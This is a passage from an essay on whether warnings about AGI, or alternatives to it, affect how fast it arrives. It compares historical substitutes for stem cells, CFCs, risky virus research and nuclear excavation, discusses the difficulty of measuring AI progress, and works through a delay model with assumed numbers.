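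Even if early warnings did speed up AGI, today's warnings may not. In 2010 hardly anyone with money took AGI seriously, so telling a rich person that it might be possible could make a real difference. Every large technology company and major government now knows that AI is powerful, so a new warning adds little on that point. It may still persuade a legislator or a student that the danger is serious.

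The same reasoning applies more strongly to promises of cures and abundance, which also present AGI as possible and powerful but give no reason to hold back. If people who fear AGI stopped warning about it to avoid attracting new builders, the public would hear only from those who promise benefits. Pairing a warning with a credible alternative also gives a frightened philanthropist something to fund other than a safer competitor to Google. Such an alternative would not have reassured Altman and Musk in 2015, however, because they worried about who would control AGI.

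## What happened when other contested technologies had safer substitutes

If Benson-Tilsen is right, a contested technology should lose support once people can get the same benefits another way. Nobody can yet check this for AGI, but four earlier technologies allow some comparison: embryonic stem cells, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and nuclear explosions for digging canals. Supporters of each promised a public good, each had serious opponents, and in each case someone proposed a less objectionable way to get the same thing.

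### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any tissue in the body. Biologists first isolated them in 1998 and hoped to use them to replace cells lost to Parkinson's disease, diabetes or spinal injuries. But collecting the cells destroys an embryo, which many people regard as killing a human being.

The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka developed the substitute. In 2006 he reprogrammed ordinary mouse cells to a state like that of embryonic cells, and in 2007 his group and an American one did the same with human cells. The moral objection had helped motivate him. Louttit (2026), in *Public Comment*, quotes him recalling that he decided "There must be another way" after looking at an embryo and thinking of his daughters.

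Scientists took up reprogrammed cells quickly, but mostly alongside embryonic ones. In *Democracy Derived?*, Scott, McCormick and colleagues (2011) examined which cells scientists used in published experiments. Only 15 papers used reprogrammed cells in 2008, compared with 161 out of 574 in 2010. But 100 of those 161 also used embryonic cells, and nearly nine in ten of all the papers that year still involved embryonic cells.

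Scientists needed embryonic cells to check that reprogrammed cells behaved as they should. One researcher told Scott and colleagues that an embryonic line called H9 "is the standard". Among senior scientists who published on reprogrammed cells in 2008 and 2009, 55 used both kinds of cell and 14 used only reprogrammed ones. Scott and colleagues concluded that a ban on funding for embryonic research would also harm research on reprogrammed cells. They also thought experienced scientists might be testing reprogrammed cells before switching to them.

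Some scientists did switch to reprogrammed cells. *Recent Trends in Research with Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Guhr, Kobold and colleagues, 2018) found that research using only these cells had overtaken embryonic research by 2015, but that embryonic research was still growing slightly. American funding followed a similar pattern, as the table of NIH spending shows. The 2006 figure comes from Lab Manager's *Latest NIH Report Provides a Snapshot*.

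| Budget year | Human embryonic cells | Human reprogrammed cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $38 million | Not yet invented |
| 2011 | $123 million | No separate figure |
| 2016 | $206 million | $335 million |
| 2019 | $306 million | $563 million |

Funding for the contested research rose eightfold in the 13 years after Yamanaka's discovery in mice. Part of the increase was due to policy, since President Bush had limited federal funding to existing embryonic lines in 2001 and President Obama relaxed the limit in 2009. The categories also overlap, because one project can use both kinds of cell. The substitute may still have slowed the growth of embryonic research, which would presumably have received some of the $563 million if reprogrammed cells hadn't existed.

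Clinical research shifted to reprogrammed cells later. Kobold, Bultjer and colleagues (2023), in *History and current status of clinical studies using human pluripotent stem cells*, counted 109 studies of treatments made from embryonic or reprogrammed cells. Most studies begun before 2018 used embryonic cells, and most of the later ones used reprogrammed cells.

Law and ethics probably explain part of the change. The main advantage of reprogrammed cells is that doctors can make them from the patient's own body, but only 10 of the 109 studies did so. Kobold and colleagues see no advantage in reprogrammed donor cells over embryonic cells, which need less manipulation and are easier to license. They note that some countries restrict embryonic cells on ethical grounds, and that German rules prevent companies from developing treatments with them. One company also had a large influence, starting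 more than three-quarters of the 18 studies of natural killer cells, immune cells that attack tumours.

Reprogrammed cells, the substitute for embryonic cells, have now reached patients first. Gladstone Institutes' *The 2026 Ogawa-Yamanaka Stem Cell Prize Awarded to Jun Takahashi* describes a clinically approved treatment for Parkinson's disease made from reprogrammed cells. Snead and Kheriaty (2026), who oppose embryonic research, noted in April that no country had fully approved a treatment made from embryonic cells.

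Reprogrammed cells also changed the public argument. In 2001 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould defended embryonic research in *The New York Times*, but wrote that he would gladly use equally flexible cells from another source, even if they took much more time and money. Louttit, who works for an anti-abortion research institute, quotes him to argue that the government should stop funding embryonic research now that such cells exist. In January 2026 the NIH stopped considering new embryonic lines for the research it funds, citing the alternatives (NIH, 2026).

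Many scientists disagreed that the alternatives were good enough. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the International Society for Stem Cell Research called embryonic cells an essential "gold standard" and said late-stage trials for diabetes and Parkinson's disease were using them. The University of California's *UC Response to NIH Pause on New Submissions* argued that scientists still needed embryonic cells as a benchmark for the alternatives.

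This episode supports Benson-Tilsen's claim that an alternative makes contested work harder to defend, but the effect was slow and depended on who was in power. Obama relaxed the funding rules in 2009, even though reprogrammed human cells had existed for two years. The 2026 pause was also mild, because scientists could still use the 503 lines already on the NIH list and the agency had not added one since December 2023.

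### Chemicals that destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and put the bubbles in plastic foam. They don't burn and are not very poisonous, so they were much safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to cut production, and later decided to phase CFCs out. Within a decade, production and consumption fell by more than 80%.

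Scholars disagree about whether substitutes made this agreement possible or the agreement produced the substitutes. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, argues that politicians could act because the replacement technology already existed. DuPont, an American company with a quarter of the CFC market, had identified HFC-134a as a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

In a 1979 report, DuPont said that alternatives to CFCs were possible in principle but would cost at least twice as much and need ten years of research, according to Grist (2011). The threat of broad American regulation soon receded, and within a year DuPont and the other producers had stopped their research on alternatives. The threat returned in 1986.

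Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, measured how research on CFC substitutes changed after the treaty. To separate the treaty's effect from general growth in chemistry, she compared possible substitutes with molecules that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. The paper's 2021 version reports that, relative to the comparison group, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500%. Contemporary reporting fits this result. The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* described a worldwide race in which even a small Florida company, Petroferm, was developing a solvent to replace CFCs.

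Both accounts can be right, because after a molecule was patented, manufacturers still had to test it for toxicity, build factories and redesign refrigerators around it. ACHR News, a trade publication on air conditioning, reports that DuPont had filed 20 patents on new refrigerants by the end of 1989 and sold its first blends in 1991, 15 years after it had identified HFC-134a. Knowing about a possible substitute probably made governments more willing to sign the treaty, which then gave companies a reason to finish developing it. As substitutes became cheaper, governments could agree on deeper cuts.

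The easiest substitutions came first. Pump sprays and other propellants could replace CFCs in most aerosol cans at little cost, and the United States banned CFCs from nearly all of them in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration was harder and took much longer.

DuPont also stood to profit. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) argue in *There's Money in the Air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable, and that international regulation offered DuPont and a few other producers new, more profitable markets. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1988 the head of the company's CFC division spoke of "an opportunity for a billion-pound market". In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. INSEAD's *DuPont's Choice* (2026) credits this move with speeding up the change across the industry.

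The company's position had changed along with its interests. At first it denied that the evidence justified any cuts, but from 1986 to 1988 it lobbied for a quick and binding international agreement, according to Smith (1998). *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". These accounts are easier to reconcile if DuPont objected mainly to the United States acting alone, which would have helped its foreign competitors, while a treaty restricted them as well.

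Falkner (2005) warns in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* against giving governments all the credit for the new technology, because companies had considerable power over which changes were technically possible. Without a substitute to sell, DuPont might have fought the treaty as hard as it had fought earlier regulation.

The substitutes, HFCs, don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to reduce their use too.

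### Experiments that make viruses more dangerous

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, announced that they had altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists often use ferrets to study how influenza spreads among people. Supporters of such experiments hoped to learn which mutations to look for in wild birds and to prepare vaccines before a pandemic began. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and cause a pandemic.

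The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani argued for safer substitutes in a 2014 *PLOS Medicine* article, *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. American high-security laboratories had recorded about two accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year). Lipsitch and Galvani estimated that if ten laboratories experimented with such pathogens for ten years, the chance of at least one infection would be almost 20%. An infected worker might not pass the virus on, but if it spread, it could kill millions of people.

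Lipsitch and Galvani then argued that safer research could produce the same public health benefits, or better ones. Scientists could study single virus proteins in a test tube, or compare the genes of flu viruses that had adapted to people with those of viruses that had not. They could also develop vaccines that work against many strains, so nobody would need to predict the next strain. Lipsitch and Galvani appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments written after the Nazi doctors' trial, which requires an experiment to produce benefits that no other method could.

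In reply, Fouchier calculated a far lower risk for his own laboratory because of its extra precautions. Supporters of the original experiments also objected, correctly, that a single protein can't show whether a whole virus will spread between animals. But that objection matters only to someone who needs to know whether the virus will spread, and a person who wants fewer deaths from influenza could accept a better vaccine instead.

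In October 2014 the American government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue. Other events that summer probably influenced the decision to pause funding more than the article did. Government laboratories may have exposed staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

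The government ended the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. One condition for approval was that no feasible, equally effective method could answer the same question with less risk. This made the argument for substitutes part of official policy, but scientists could meet the condition by asking a question that only the dangerous experiment could answer. Reviewers soon approved projects by both Kawaoka and Fouchier.

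Policy became stricter after the Covid-19 pandemic, which many people suspected had started in a laboratory. In May 2024 the White House announced broader rules, due to take effect a year later. In May 2025 the president ordered officials to replace them and suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. Safer alternatives existed throughout this period, so they can't explain why the government stopped the work in 2014, allowed it in 2017 and stopped it again in 2025. Accidents and the fear of them are a better explanation.

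### Peaceful nuclear explosions

Project Plowshare was an American programme to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering. The Atomic Energy Commission, which also made the country's nuclear weapons, started it in 1957. Its supporters proposed to blast a harbour in Alaska and a new canal through Central America, and to release natural gas trapped in rock.

They also used these promises against a proposed ban on nuclear tests. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told President Eisenhower that a ban would stop scientists from developing cleaner explosives and using them for peaceful purposes. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, was more open that the promises were partly meant to protect weapons work. He said in 1958 that the programme should help to create a climate of world opinion "more favorable to weapons development and tests".

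The promise of peaceful nuclear explosions didn't prevent a test ban. The United States stopped testing for almost three years from late 1958, and in 1963 it signed a treaty that prohibited nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. American negotiators had wanted an exception for peaceful explosions but gave it up when the Soviet Union objected. The treaty allowed underground explosions if no radioactive debris left the country, which made it very difficult to excavate a canal but still permitted natural gas experiments.

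Plowshare carried out 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The best known, Sedan, moved about 12 million tons of earth in Nevada and left a crater almost 400 metres wide. Its fallout drifted across several states. The commission abandoned the Alaskan harbour after opposition from local Inupiat people and from biologists it had hired. In 1970 an official study of the proposed canal recommended conventional digging because nobody had shown that nuclear excavation would work.

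The gas experiments released gas, but it was slightly radioactive and no company sold it to the public. Drillers already had a substitute, hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid and had been used commercially since 1949. In 1974 Colorado's voters required a referendum before any further nuclear explosion in the state. The programme ended in 1977.

Plowshare failed mainly because excavators and ordinary wells, which were older than the programme, did the job without making anything radioactive, and because local people objected. The Soviet Union had similar alternatives, but it carried out more than 120 peaceful nuclear explosions and continued until 1988. Its officials didn't have to persuade gas customers or win a referendum.

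The end of Plowshare also shows that the loss of promised benefits can have little effect on work that has another justification. American weapons tests, which had been justified mainly by national defence from the start, continued underground until 1992, 15 years after the programme closed.

### What the outcomes depended on

The four outcomes seem to have depended on how close the substitute was to the original, who profited from it, and whether the law restricted the original.

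| Technology | How close was the substitute? | Who profited from it? | Did the law restrict the original? | What happened to the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embryonic stem cells | Very close | Often the same scientists | Partly, through funding rules and some national laws | It grew for at least 13 years but lost its lead |
| CFCs | Close, after years of development | The same producers | Yes, by treaty | It fell by over 80% in a decade |
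| Altered viruses | Close for public health, but not for every scientific question | Mostly other scientists | Partly, through funding rules | It stopped and restarted |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Very close, and usually cheaper | Builders and drillers | Partly, by treaty | It ended, but weapons tests continued |

A close substitute was not enough on its own to shrink embryonic research. CFCs declined fastest and were the only technology that met all three conditions, so the table cannot show whether the treaty or DuPont's profits alone would have been enough. However, the producers stopped their research on substitutes around 1980, which suggests that they needed the threat of regulation.

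These four cases can't show how often substitutes weaken a contested technology. They are famous partly because people fought over them for years. A technology that disappeared quietly when something better came along would have left much less of a record, and so would a promised substitute that never worked. Four other cases could easily all be successes or all be failures.

The alternatives to AGI are only partial substitutes, because they could match it on clean energy but not on the speed of medical progress. Switching would also be harder for AI engineers, who would have to learn a new field to work on reprogenetics or drug research, than for stem-cell scientists, who could adopt reprogrammed cells in their existing laboratories.

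The profit motive for switching to a substitute is weaker for AGI than it was for CFCs. AI companies could sell specialized tools, and chipmakers would gladly supply the chips. But DuPont changed its position when its old product was becoming less profitable, whereas AI companies expect more general systems to earn them far more than they earn now. If a drug company cured Alzheimer's disease, the profits would go to its own shareholders rather than to the AI companies. An alternative would have to make the AGI companies richer to give them the reason DuPont had to change its position.

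AGI scores lowest on law, since no treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Some developers say they would accept international rules, much as DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law that would have left its foreign competitors unregulated. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A treaty on AGI would need a similar measure, such as limits on selling advanced chips to countries that didn't join.

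Supporters of alternatives to AGI usually expect the alternatives to come first and reduce demand for AGI. But governments agreed on the first cuts to CFCs when the main substitutes for use in refrigeration were still years from being sold. If AGI is similar, investors may not fully fund the alternatives until they expect governments to restrict AGI.

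## Why the effect on pace is hard to measure

Suppose an alternative to AGI got its funding and many people came to believe in it. To measure how much this slowed AGI, researchers would have to compare the date when AI reached some fixed level of ability with the date when it would have reached that level if nobody had believed in the alternative. They could observe only the first date.

Developers have promised cures and abundance for years, and people who joined the field because of those promises may now stay for the pay or the research. The promises could therefore have brought AGI much closer in the past, even if it would hardly be delayed if developers stopped making them today.

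To answer either question, researchers would need to measure how fast AI is advancing and what people believe about its benefits, and then show that the beliefs had affected the speed.

### Measures of pace

Outsiders know less than they used to about the inputs to AI research. According to the AI Index Report (Stanford HAI, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes or training times of several of their largest systems. Outside researchers can still estimate how much computing power a company used to train a model.

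The world's supply of AI chips is a poor measure of the computing power that goes into building AGI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers combined probably used less than half. The computing power these developers use can therefore grow faster than the world's supply if they take a larger share of it.

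A company's total also includes safety work. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (Anthropic, September 2026) proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. In one week of July, 6% of Anthropic's research computing went to safety, according to Globaia, which publishes charts of AI progress. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, planned to check this division. Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

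Epoch AI measures outputs by combining more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI, into one index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Revenue is another sign of progress, since customers pay more for systems that do more. Todd (2026) calculated how fast it was growing at the leading developers in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* In the table, the figures for computing power, task length and Anthropic's index come from Globaia, and the others come from Epoch AI and Todd.

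| Measure | Input or output? | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train leading models | Input | Grew about fivefold a year from 2020 |
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | Output | Rose 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for older kinds of model |
| Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index | Output | Rose 29 points a year from October 2025, compared with 15 before |
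| Length of software tasks | Output | Doubled every 129 days from 2023 |
| WeirdML, a programming test | Output | Showed no acceleration by April 2026 |
| Revenue of leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini | Output, and a source of money for inputs | Grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in part of 2026 |

The gap between inputs and outputs is clearest at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically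 accelerating AI research right now* that the number of human researchers had kept growing at roughly its old rate. Someone who counted only people and chips would therefore have missed the change. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Measures of output also give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures but none on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They may be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at medical research, the ability that matters most for the promised cures.

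Small choices of method can greatly change the estimated pace of progress. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the old pace, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier analysis by Anthropic, which found that progress became 1.86 times as fast if it assumed the trend changed with its Opus 4.5 model, and 4.28 times as fast if it assumed the change came one model later. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for task length since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

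Tests also become less useful as AI improves. Stanford HAI reports that designers expected some tests to stay difficult for years, but AI now masters them within months. METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours.

The most informative data are often secret. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. METR also saw estimates of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms were improving, which would measure what its researchers achieve fairly directly. Anthropic removed these estimates from the public report, along with most of the other evidence METR had found most useful, to avoid helping competitors.

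### Promises and progress affect each other

Even with perfect measures, a researcher who found that promises and progress had increased together wouldn't know which had caused the other. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April of that year, six months before the essay, and a 40% acceleration in task length to the same month as the essay. This timing doesn't suggest that the essay caused either acceleration. Epoch AI links both to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Early results from such models could have made Amodei more optimistic.

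Progress in AI prompts people to talk about it. *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (Coast FM, February 2026) described how people in technology awaited each update to METR's chart of task lengths with excitement and unease. A developer whose system has just set a record can promise more, and listeners have better reason to believe those promises.

Promises and progress can also rise together because something else affects both. When an AI company's sales grow, it can buy more chips, and its predictions of abundance sound more plausible. A researcher comparing different years would then find more promises in those with faster progress, even if nobody had ever acted on one.

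### A few companies and their staff

Economists often measure the effect of an event by comparing many similar companies, some affected by it and some not. That isn't possible here, because only three companies have set the pace. In Epoch AI's records up to the summer of 2026, every model that took the top score after March 2023 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. With so few, a change of leader or one lucky discovery at any of them could easily hide the effect of a promise.

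One company could also slow down without much effect on the best score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed that score about seven weeks later. After OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro set a record in December 2025, other companies took about four months to pass it. If OpenAI had never existed and its competitors had worked at the same speed, AI would have reached those two scores only about seven weeks and four months later. The real delay might have been longer, because competitors learn from OpenAI and hurry to beat it. The scores are also uncertain by several points.

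Researchers could ask staff what motivates them, but people are unreliable judges of their own work. In an experiment, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. People probably find their motives even harder to judge than their speed, and have more reason to give a flattering answer. METR (2026) also criticized a survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, partly because it was small and earlier work had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

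Staff's public statements don't establish what they will do either. The Korean-language post *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They were worried enough to sign it but still worked for the companies.

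Counting how many people leave would be easier, but it could exaggerate the effect, because a company can hire replacements and many leavers join a competitor. The count would include Tulloch's departure from Thinking Machines, for example, even though he left to join Meta. To measure the loss to AGI research as a whole, someone would have to follow each leaver to their next job and find out how good their replacement was.

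AI is also taking over some of the researchers' work. Anthropic divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and estimated the share of that work led by its own model, Claude, meaning that Claude did most of a task and a person approved the result. Globaia gives the share as 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. These figures are approximate, since Claude helped produce the ratings, and two staff members who rated the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. But if the share is rising anything like this fast, a study of how much researchers mattered in 2024 could be badly out of date by 2027.

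People still make the most important decisions in AI development. Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that staff at leading developers still chose what to work on, what to release and how to divide computing power, with only modest help from AI. A loss of belief in the benefits might therefore affect pace more among a few dozen senior people than among thousands of engineers. It would also be harder to detect, because a survey of a few dozen people can't measure small changes.

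### Belief in progress in old books

Historians and psychologists have faced a similar problem in trying to show that a culture's beliefs affect how much it invents. They can't interview people from past centuries, so they analyse what those people wrote.

In *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026) used computers to analyse 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900 to find out whether British culture had connected science and industry with progress before and during the Industrial Revolution. They found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. Works that combined science with political economy, the early study of trade and government, used more language about progress during the Enlightenment. So did works about industry from the eighteenth century on, especially those that also dealt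 with science and political economy.

A belief must come before an invention to have caused it, so the dates matter a great deal. In a January 2024 version of the study, Almelhem and colleagues analysed 173,031 works and found that writing about industry had become more progress-minded in the seventeenth century, well before the Industrial Revolution. The 2026 version puts this change in the eighteenth century, when the Industrial Revolution began. The later date makes it easier to argue that the new machines inspired the books. Even if the earlier date is right, growing trade might have encouraged both optimism and invention.

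In *The Achieving Society* (1961), the psychologist David McClelland proposed that economies grow faster when their people have a stronger need for achievement, by which he meant a wish to do things well. He had helped develop a way to score this motive in the stories people tell. Researchers adapted it to children's schoolbooks and other texts, according to *David C. McClelland*, a profile by SPSP, a society of psychologists. For example, a story about a boy who works hard to build a better boat would score highly.

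These studies often measured the motive well before the growth. One compared English literature from 1550 to 1800 with the growth of London's coal imports 50 years later. That delay makes it unlikely that the growth produced the literature, though a third factor could still explain both. Another compared American schoolbooks from 1800 to 1950 with the number of patents, and found that achievement themes and patents both rose until about 1890 and then fell. But when later researchers compared schoolbooks with economic growth in other periods, they often found no relationship.

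McClelland also tried to change the motive directly, which is a better test of cause and effect. In 1969 his consulting firm began a programme on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, promising economic growth through motivation training. It ended in failure three years later. The island was in political turmoil at the time, so the failure doesn't disprove the theory, but it doesn't support the idea that changing people's motives will change an economy either.

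Researchers could count how often AI companies, newspapers and politicians mention cures and abundance, and test whether such talk rises before spending does. But a text shows only what its author chose to publish, not whether anyone believed it. Surveys measure belief more directly, but nobody can go back and survey investors and students in 2010.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

Even if researchers can't measure the effect, they can calculate how large it would be under stated assumptions. The numbers below illustrate the calculation and are not a forecast.

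Assume that AGI would otherwise arrive in three years, and that the pace of research is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power 0.4. This means that doubling the number of researchers would speed up the work by only 32%, because they also need chips for their experiments and tend to duplicate one another's efforts. If a fraction f of researchers leave at the start and nobody replaces them, then

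delay = 3 years × [(1 − f)^−0.4 − 1]

A loss of 1% would delay AGI by about four days, and a loss of 30% by about five and a half months.

The power of 0.4 is an assumption, but close to some informed guesses. In a July 2026 note, METR guessed that the pace of AI progress would double if researchers worked about 3.5 times as fast, which implies a power of 0.55. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that doubling the pace would take a fivefold speed-up, which implies 0.43. It also suggests that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about an eightfold speed-up, which implies 0.33.

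Cotra arrives at a lower figure by breaking the process into steps. Progress depends on both better algorithms and larger training runs. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If researchers' labour and chips for experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that labour might now have to be about ten times as productive to double the pace, which implies a power of 0.3.

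The next table shows how the delay changes with the assumed power.

| Assumed loss of researchers | Power of 0.33 | Power of 0.4 | Power of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.6 days | 4.4 days | 6.1 days |
| 10% | 39 days | 47 days | 65 days |
| 30% | 4.5 months | 5.5 months | 7.8 months |

All these guesses are about making each researcher faster, which helps more than hiring extra people who have to coordinate with one another, so the power for a change in the number of researchers could be lower than any in the table. But if the people who left were unusually good, or made the important decisions, losing 1% of researchers could reduce useful work by more than 1%.

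Hiring replacements and automating research would both shorten the delay. If companies replaced two-thirds of the 30% of researchers who left, the delay would fall from five and a half months to about a month and a half. If AI did half the research and could fully substitute for people, a 30% loss of human researchers would reduce total labour by only 15%, and the delay would be about two and a half months. If AI still depended on people to choose the experiments, the delay could be longer.

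A change in the law could matter without anyone leaving. If a credible alternative raised the chance of a one-year legal delay from 10% to 12%, for example, the average delay would grow by 2% of a year, or about a week. That is more than the effect of losing 1% of researchers. But in 98 cases out of 100 the alternative would make no difference, and in the other two it would delay AGI by a year. Someone looking back would almost certainly see no effect, even if the estimate of a week had been exactly right.

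AGI could instead arrive sooner if developers hurried to stay ahead of amplified people, as Benson-Tilsen warns. Under the same assumptions, a 5% increase in research labour would bring AGI forward by about three weeks. That would outweigh both the loss of 1% of researchers and the two-point rise in the chance of a legal delay.

Current measures of pace are too imprecise to detect most of these changes. A 1% loss of researchers would reduce the pace by 0.4%, and even a 30% loss would reduce it by only 13%. If Anthropic's pace fell by 13%, from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.65, it would still be within METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

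### Tests that researchers could run

No feasible test would measure the delay itself, but some could provide better estimates of the numbers assumed in the example, such as the share of researchers who would leave.

An AGI company could randomly vary its job adverts. One version might describe the technical problem, another might add that the work could help to cure diseases, and a third might also say how other laboratories are pursuing the same cures without AGI. Researchers would compare how many people applied, how able they were and what pay they wanted. Most earlier experiments on purpose in recruitment had no version like the third, which is needed to test the argument about alternatives.

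This experiment would have to show each version of the advert to about 13,500 people to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share who apply from 10% to 9%. It also wouldn't measure any effect on existing staff, or show whether fewer applications would slow a company that already rejects most applicants. And an AGI company has little reason to pay for adverts that might put people off.

Surveys can be designed to hide each person's answer, which may make people more honest. In a list experiment, half the participants see four ordinary statements, such as "I enjoy working with my colleagues", and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The other half do the same with those four statements plus a sensitive one, such as "I would still work on AGI if other people had already cured the major diseases". If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.7, about 60% of people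 agree with the sensitive statement.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. With 160 participants, as in the CSET survey of AI professionals, and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error would be about 31 percentage points either way. It would still be about 11 points if all 1,386 signatories of the statement on pacing took part. The method also can't correct for people who are wrong about their own motives, or who sincerely predict that they would leave and then stay for the pay.

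In an event study, researchers look for a sudden change just after surprising news. If Wood's planned experiment doubled the remaining lifespan of middle-aged mice, they could check whether job applications to AGI companies fell in the following weeks compared with those to other software companies. They could also track resignations, politicians' speeches and Anthropic's share price.

AI share prices would be hard to interpret because they reflect expected profits, not the pace of research. Investors might even buy AI shares after the news if they expected longevity companies to need more AI tools. A major AI release in the same week could hide any effect on applications, and rumours about the mice might have changed people's minds months earlier. If AI had helped design the treatments, the news would also make AI look more useful, so researchers couldn't tell whether people were responding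 to the new route to longer lives or to AI's success.
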